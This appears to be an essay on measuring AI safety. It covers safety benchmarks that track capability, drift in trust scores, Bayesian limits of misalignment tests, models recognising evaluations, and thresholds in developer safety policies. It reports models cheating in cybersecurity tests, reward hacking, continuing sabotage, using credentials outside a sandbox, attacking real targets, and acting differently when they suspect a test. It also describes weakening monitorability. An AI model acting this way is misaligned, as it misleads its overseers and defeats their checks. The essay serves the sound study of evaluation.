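Average error and accuracy weight all mistakes equally, which is rarely right for risk. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. Indicator A catches 90% of the dangerous models but flags 30% of the safe ones, while indicator B catches 60% and flags 2%.

| Indicator | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Total mistakes | Cost if a miss counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
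| A | 1 | 27 | 28 | 127 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 402 |

Indicator B is far more accurate than indicator A, but A is the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than about eight times as bad as flagging a safe one. To compare them this way, the evaluator has to know what share of dangerous models each indicator misses. A record with only one or two dangerous models gives almost no information about that share, so evaluators usually estimate it from milder failures or from models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

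### Safety scores that track capability

In 2024, *Safetywashing* examined whether common safety benchmarks measured anything apart from capability. It compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability and training compute, and found high correlations for many of the benchmarks. A developer can use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, hence the title. The paper adds that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, because random numbers would also have a low correlation.

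A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon should track capability, because that is what it is meant to measure. Tracking capability is a problem in tests of what a model tends to do. If stronger models are both better at answering safety questions and able to do more damage, the safety score will rise along with the danger.

One way to look for signal beyond capability is partial correlation, which measures how closely an indicator i tracks a target y among models of equal capability c:

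r(i, y | c) = (r_iy − r_ic r_yc) / √[(1 − r_ic²)(1 − r_yc²)]

Suppose capability correlates at 0.80 with the target, and the evaluator is considering two indicators:

| Indicator | Correlation with target | Correlation with capability | Partial correlation | Variance explained together with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 64.5% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 76.0% |

Capability alone explains 64% of the variance in the target, so indicator A adds almost nothing, despite its high correlation with the target. Indicator B is more useful, but with only twelve models, the 95% interval for its partial correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.87, so even an effect this large would be hard to distinguish from zero. A stricter check is to predict the target for held-out model families from capability alone, then from capability and the indicator together, as Gevers and Daelemans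 did with commonsense benchmarks.

Some later tests of behaviour don't show the pattern that *Safetywashing* found. AISI measured how often five models cheated in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching online for the answer or attacking systems outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
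|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI found no clear link between the rates and capability, but five models from two companies are too few to rule one out. It thinks that training methods, including alignment training, matter a lot. The differences among OpenAI's models may also be due to chance, since GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

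Such rates also do not change steadily from one model to the next. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, and found that Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. A trend fitted to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have been badly wrong about Opus 4.7.

The differences between developers can be much larger. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models reward hack, meaning they pursue a higher score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 0.8% comes from 25 test scenarios and may not be a good guide to the model's behavior in others. For instance, it fits poorly with thezvi's impression that the same model pursues whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

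### The trust-benchmark audit

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a buyer who has a safety score for last year's model can assume that the new version is about as safe. The study covered four lines of open chat models, with three generations in each. It used five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions from each and three ways of wording the prompt. This gave 40 changes in score between adjacent generations.

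The average change was 8.0 percentage points in one direction or the other. If nothing but random sampling had moved the scores, the expected average would have been about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse. The results differ a good deal between the lines, as one can calculate from the published scores:

| Release line | Average change, in points | Changes for the worse, out of ten |
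|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | 4 |
| Gemma | 8.3 | 5 |
| Yi | 8.6 | 3 |
| Qwen | 11.3 | 7 |

One fairness test, BBQ, accounts for more than a third of the total change in scores. Qwen's BBQ score rose from 40.7% to 65.0%, then fell to 43.0%, so neither the latest score nor the trend would have been a good forecast. Without BBQ, the average change is still 6.4 points.

Relative safety didn't last either. The line with the best score on a benchmark lost its lead in nine of ten cases. If the order of the four lines had been random each time, this would have happened in seven or eight. There is no sign of persistence, though with so few lines, some can't be ruled out.

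The scores also show roughly how well one trust score can replace another. Across the twelve models, the ten pairs of benchmarks have an average correlation of about 0.11, compared with 0.79 for Zhu's twelve capability benchmarks. The one strong correlation, 0.90, is between the two safety tests, both of which use yes-or-no answers. Dropping a trust benchmark as redundant is therefore probably riskier than dropping a capability benchmark.

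However, noise may explain part of the weak correlation. All the scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, lie between 49.5% and 58.3%, close to the 50% expected from random choice. The test set-up may also explain some of the changes in scores. The models could write at most 64 tokens, and one of the three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and counted the last letter in the reply as the answer. A newer model that reasons for longer could be cut off before reaching its conclusion and score lower without being less truthful.

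Fan and colleagues tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters and used modified versions of four of the five benchmarks, so the 8 points shouldn't be applied to leading commercial models. Their advice is modest and seems right. A trust score should include the exact model version and test date, and evaluators should repeat the test when a materially new version comes out.

### Choosing models with a misalignment test

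A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a developer has a reasonably good test for misalignment, there is an argument for using it only to choose among finished models, and never to train them.

Imagine that the developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, and that each works 10% of the time. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned ones fail it 90% of the time. The developer trains a model, applies the test, discards the model if it fails, and tries another idea. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

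(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, the result may be much worse. This assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to go from failing the test to passing it. Training would then tend to make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%.

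The initial odds that the model is aligned are 1 to 9. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9 and makes them even, a 50% chance. Passing a second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%, if the two tests make independent mistakes. If they always make the same mistakes, the second pass adds no information and the chance stays at 50%.

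Real tests will mostly overlap in part. If half of the misaligned models that fooled the first test also fool the second, and 95% of the aligned models that passed the first also pass the second, then passing both raises the odds that a model is aligned from even to 1.9 to 1, or 66%. Two tests that both rely on a model's written reasoning are likely to miss the same misaligned model if it leaves its real aims out of that reasoning. Combining one of them with a test of the model's internal workings, or with records of what it did in actual use, should help more. But researchers can measure the overlap only on models they know to be misaligned, and these are mostly models they made misaligned on purpose.

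The quality of the test can also change between generations. Suppose misaligned models of the next generation pass 60% of the time, perhaps because they have become better at recognising tests. A single pass then means a 14% chance of alignment:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14.

The share of all models that pass rises from 18% to 63%, while the share that are aligned stays the same. An evaluator who looked only at pass rates would conclude that models had become much safer.

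Even if its premises are granted, one weakness of the argument is that it only works if a reasonable share of models are aligned to begin with. If only 1% are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The other is that training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails, that is also evidence against the second, and a pass only brings the second model's chance back to 10%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always end up with one, whether or not the ideas work. Averaged over all outcomes, the chance that this model is aligned is 10%, the same as before any testing.

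Critics also reply that training and testing can't be cleanly separated. Ordinary training already rewards many things that resemble alignment tests, and text from the internet may include descriptions of the tests. Repeated selection also adds pressure, because developers build on whatever scored best last time instead of drawing ideas at random. They also tend to keep the highest score rather than any passing one, and the highest score tends to overstate true performance, as in any selection of this kind.

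Training on a test can also be worth the damage to the test. What matters is the final odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% but lowers the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate from 9 to 3. A model that passes then has a 67% chance of being aligned (odds of 2 to 1), compared with 50% if the test is used only for selection. If training raises the share only to 20% and every model now passes, the chance is 20%.

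Therefore, neither rule is always right. But the developer can estimate whether training has helped only with tests that were not used in it, so there is a strong case for holding back at least one good test and counting how many models the developer has already rejected based on it.

### When a model recognises the test

Models now often consider whether they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one AISI test before release. Apollo Research (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all reported models speculating in their reasoning that they were in a test. This seems to be partly a by-product of making models more capable. OpenAI found that its models, from o3 onwards, reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen as capability training continued.

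This matters for comparisons between generations because a change in awareness can look like a change in behaviour. If a model recognises a test in a share a of runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose two model generations both misbehave in 5% of the tests they recognise and 40% of those they don't. The older generation recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 90%, so their measured misbehaviour rates are 33% and 8.5%. This looks like a large improvement, but in real use, where neither mistakes the situation for a test, both would misbehave 40% of the time.

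peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found what may be an example. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, yet peralice judged that the two exploited weak graders to a similar extent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. Such measurements are expensive, so the comparison covers only this one change to the prompt.

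Anthropic's own results for the same underlying model raise a similar question. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

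According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. A second set of measurements gives some support to the training explanation. Anthropic had investigators look inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results. Next to the sandbox figures, they look like this:

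| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same level of awareness, but their sandbox rates differed by a factor of six. If awareness were the main cause, those rates would probably be closer. This evidence is limited because Anthropic measured awareness in different tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic also says little about how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

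It isn't obvious which way a model's awareness of being tested will bias its results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their test results were therefore too pessimistic, perhaps because of what they thought the test was for. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped compare models even though its rates were inaccurate. An evaluator who needs the rate itself, such as a regulator with a fixed limit, can't correct for awareness by adding a few points.

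A bad result is usually stronger evidence than a good one. In AISI tests, Mythos 5 attacked real targets and affected real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave unsound reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation.

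How far an evaluator can trust a good result depends on how well the model could have hidden a bad one. Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities that would help a model do this, including recognising tests and controlling what it writes in its reasoning. These abilities are growing. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student about six minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports from AISI's work. An evaluator who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning can therefore conclude less from this than a year ago. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

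Realistic tests also become outdated. OpenAI notes that an environment that looked real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. It partly avoids this by having different models continue the same real conversations, with personal details removed, because these contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. When a task uses software tools, another model has to imitate the tools' replies, and its mistakes can reveal the test.

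When comparing generations, it makes sense to run the old and new models on the same new test, with more and with fewer clues that it is a test, and report both rates. If the gap between the two rates has grown, as it did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the fall in the headline rate is partly due to a change in what the test measures.

### Thresholds in safety policies

Developers' safety policies set thresholds beyond which the developer has to take further precautions. Most of these thresholds, unlike the proposed limits on perplexity, refer to particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or AI that speeds up its own development. A developer can't tell from a single score whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it needs a way to combine many scores.

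A mechanical rule for combining indicators can flag too many safe models or miss too many dangerous ones. Suppose there are ten independent indicators, and each catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. If one flag is enough, the rule catches almost every dangerous model but also flags 40% of the safe ones. If all ten must flag a model, the rule flags almost no safe models but catches only 35% of the dangerous ones. Real indicators have correlated errors, which makes both figures less extreme.

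It helps to add a second stage, in which a single flag only starts an expert assessment. If that assessment catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones, the whole procedure catches about 90% of dangerous models and wrongly stops about 2% of safe ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses this combination. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes it as pairing automated tests that can run at scale with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers.

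In practice, the last step is a judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though mostly well. In the tests for biological risk, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed the decision. To check whether such a threshold works, an evaluator needs that result written down in advance.

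Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI doubles the company's rate of progress in AI research. For the recent rate, thezvi quotes an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and adds that 32 of 100 repeated fits gave 2 or more. The central estimate is below the threshold, and Anthropic did not treat it as crossed in its report on Mythos 5.2. If the 32 fits are taken to mean roughly a 32% chance that the rate was above the threshold, Anthropic should act as though it had crossed whenever wrongly doing nothing would cause more than about twice as much harm as acting needlessly.

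The policy's wording also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. The day after releasing the model, the company stated that it had met the threshold on that basis. This wording makes sense when the indicator lags behind the danger, but it replaces part of the measurement with a forecast.

Misalignment is harder to express as a number, so Anthropic rates the risk in words and supports the rating with an argument based on several kinds of evidence. *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and capabilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways outsiders can't read. It also has a section on whether training has contaminated the evidence, the same concern raised by training on a misalignment test. For later models, Anthropic mainly reports what has changed since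 the previous assessment. thezvi warns that this makes it easy to dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument that is no longer convincing.

Incidents have sometimes changed judgements of risk more than test scores have. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it showed failures that existing tests had not covered. The company built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. Reweighting the scores from the earlier tests would not have revealed the failures, because those tests were based on experience with models that worked for shorter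 periods and did not measure them.
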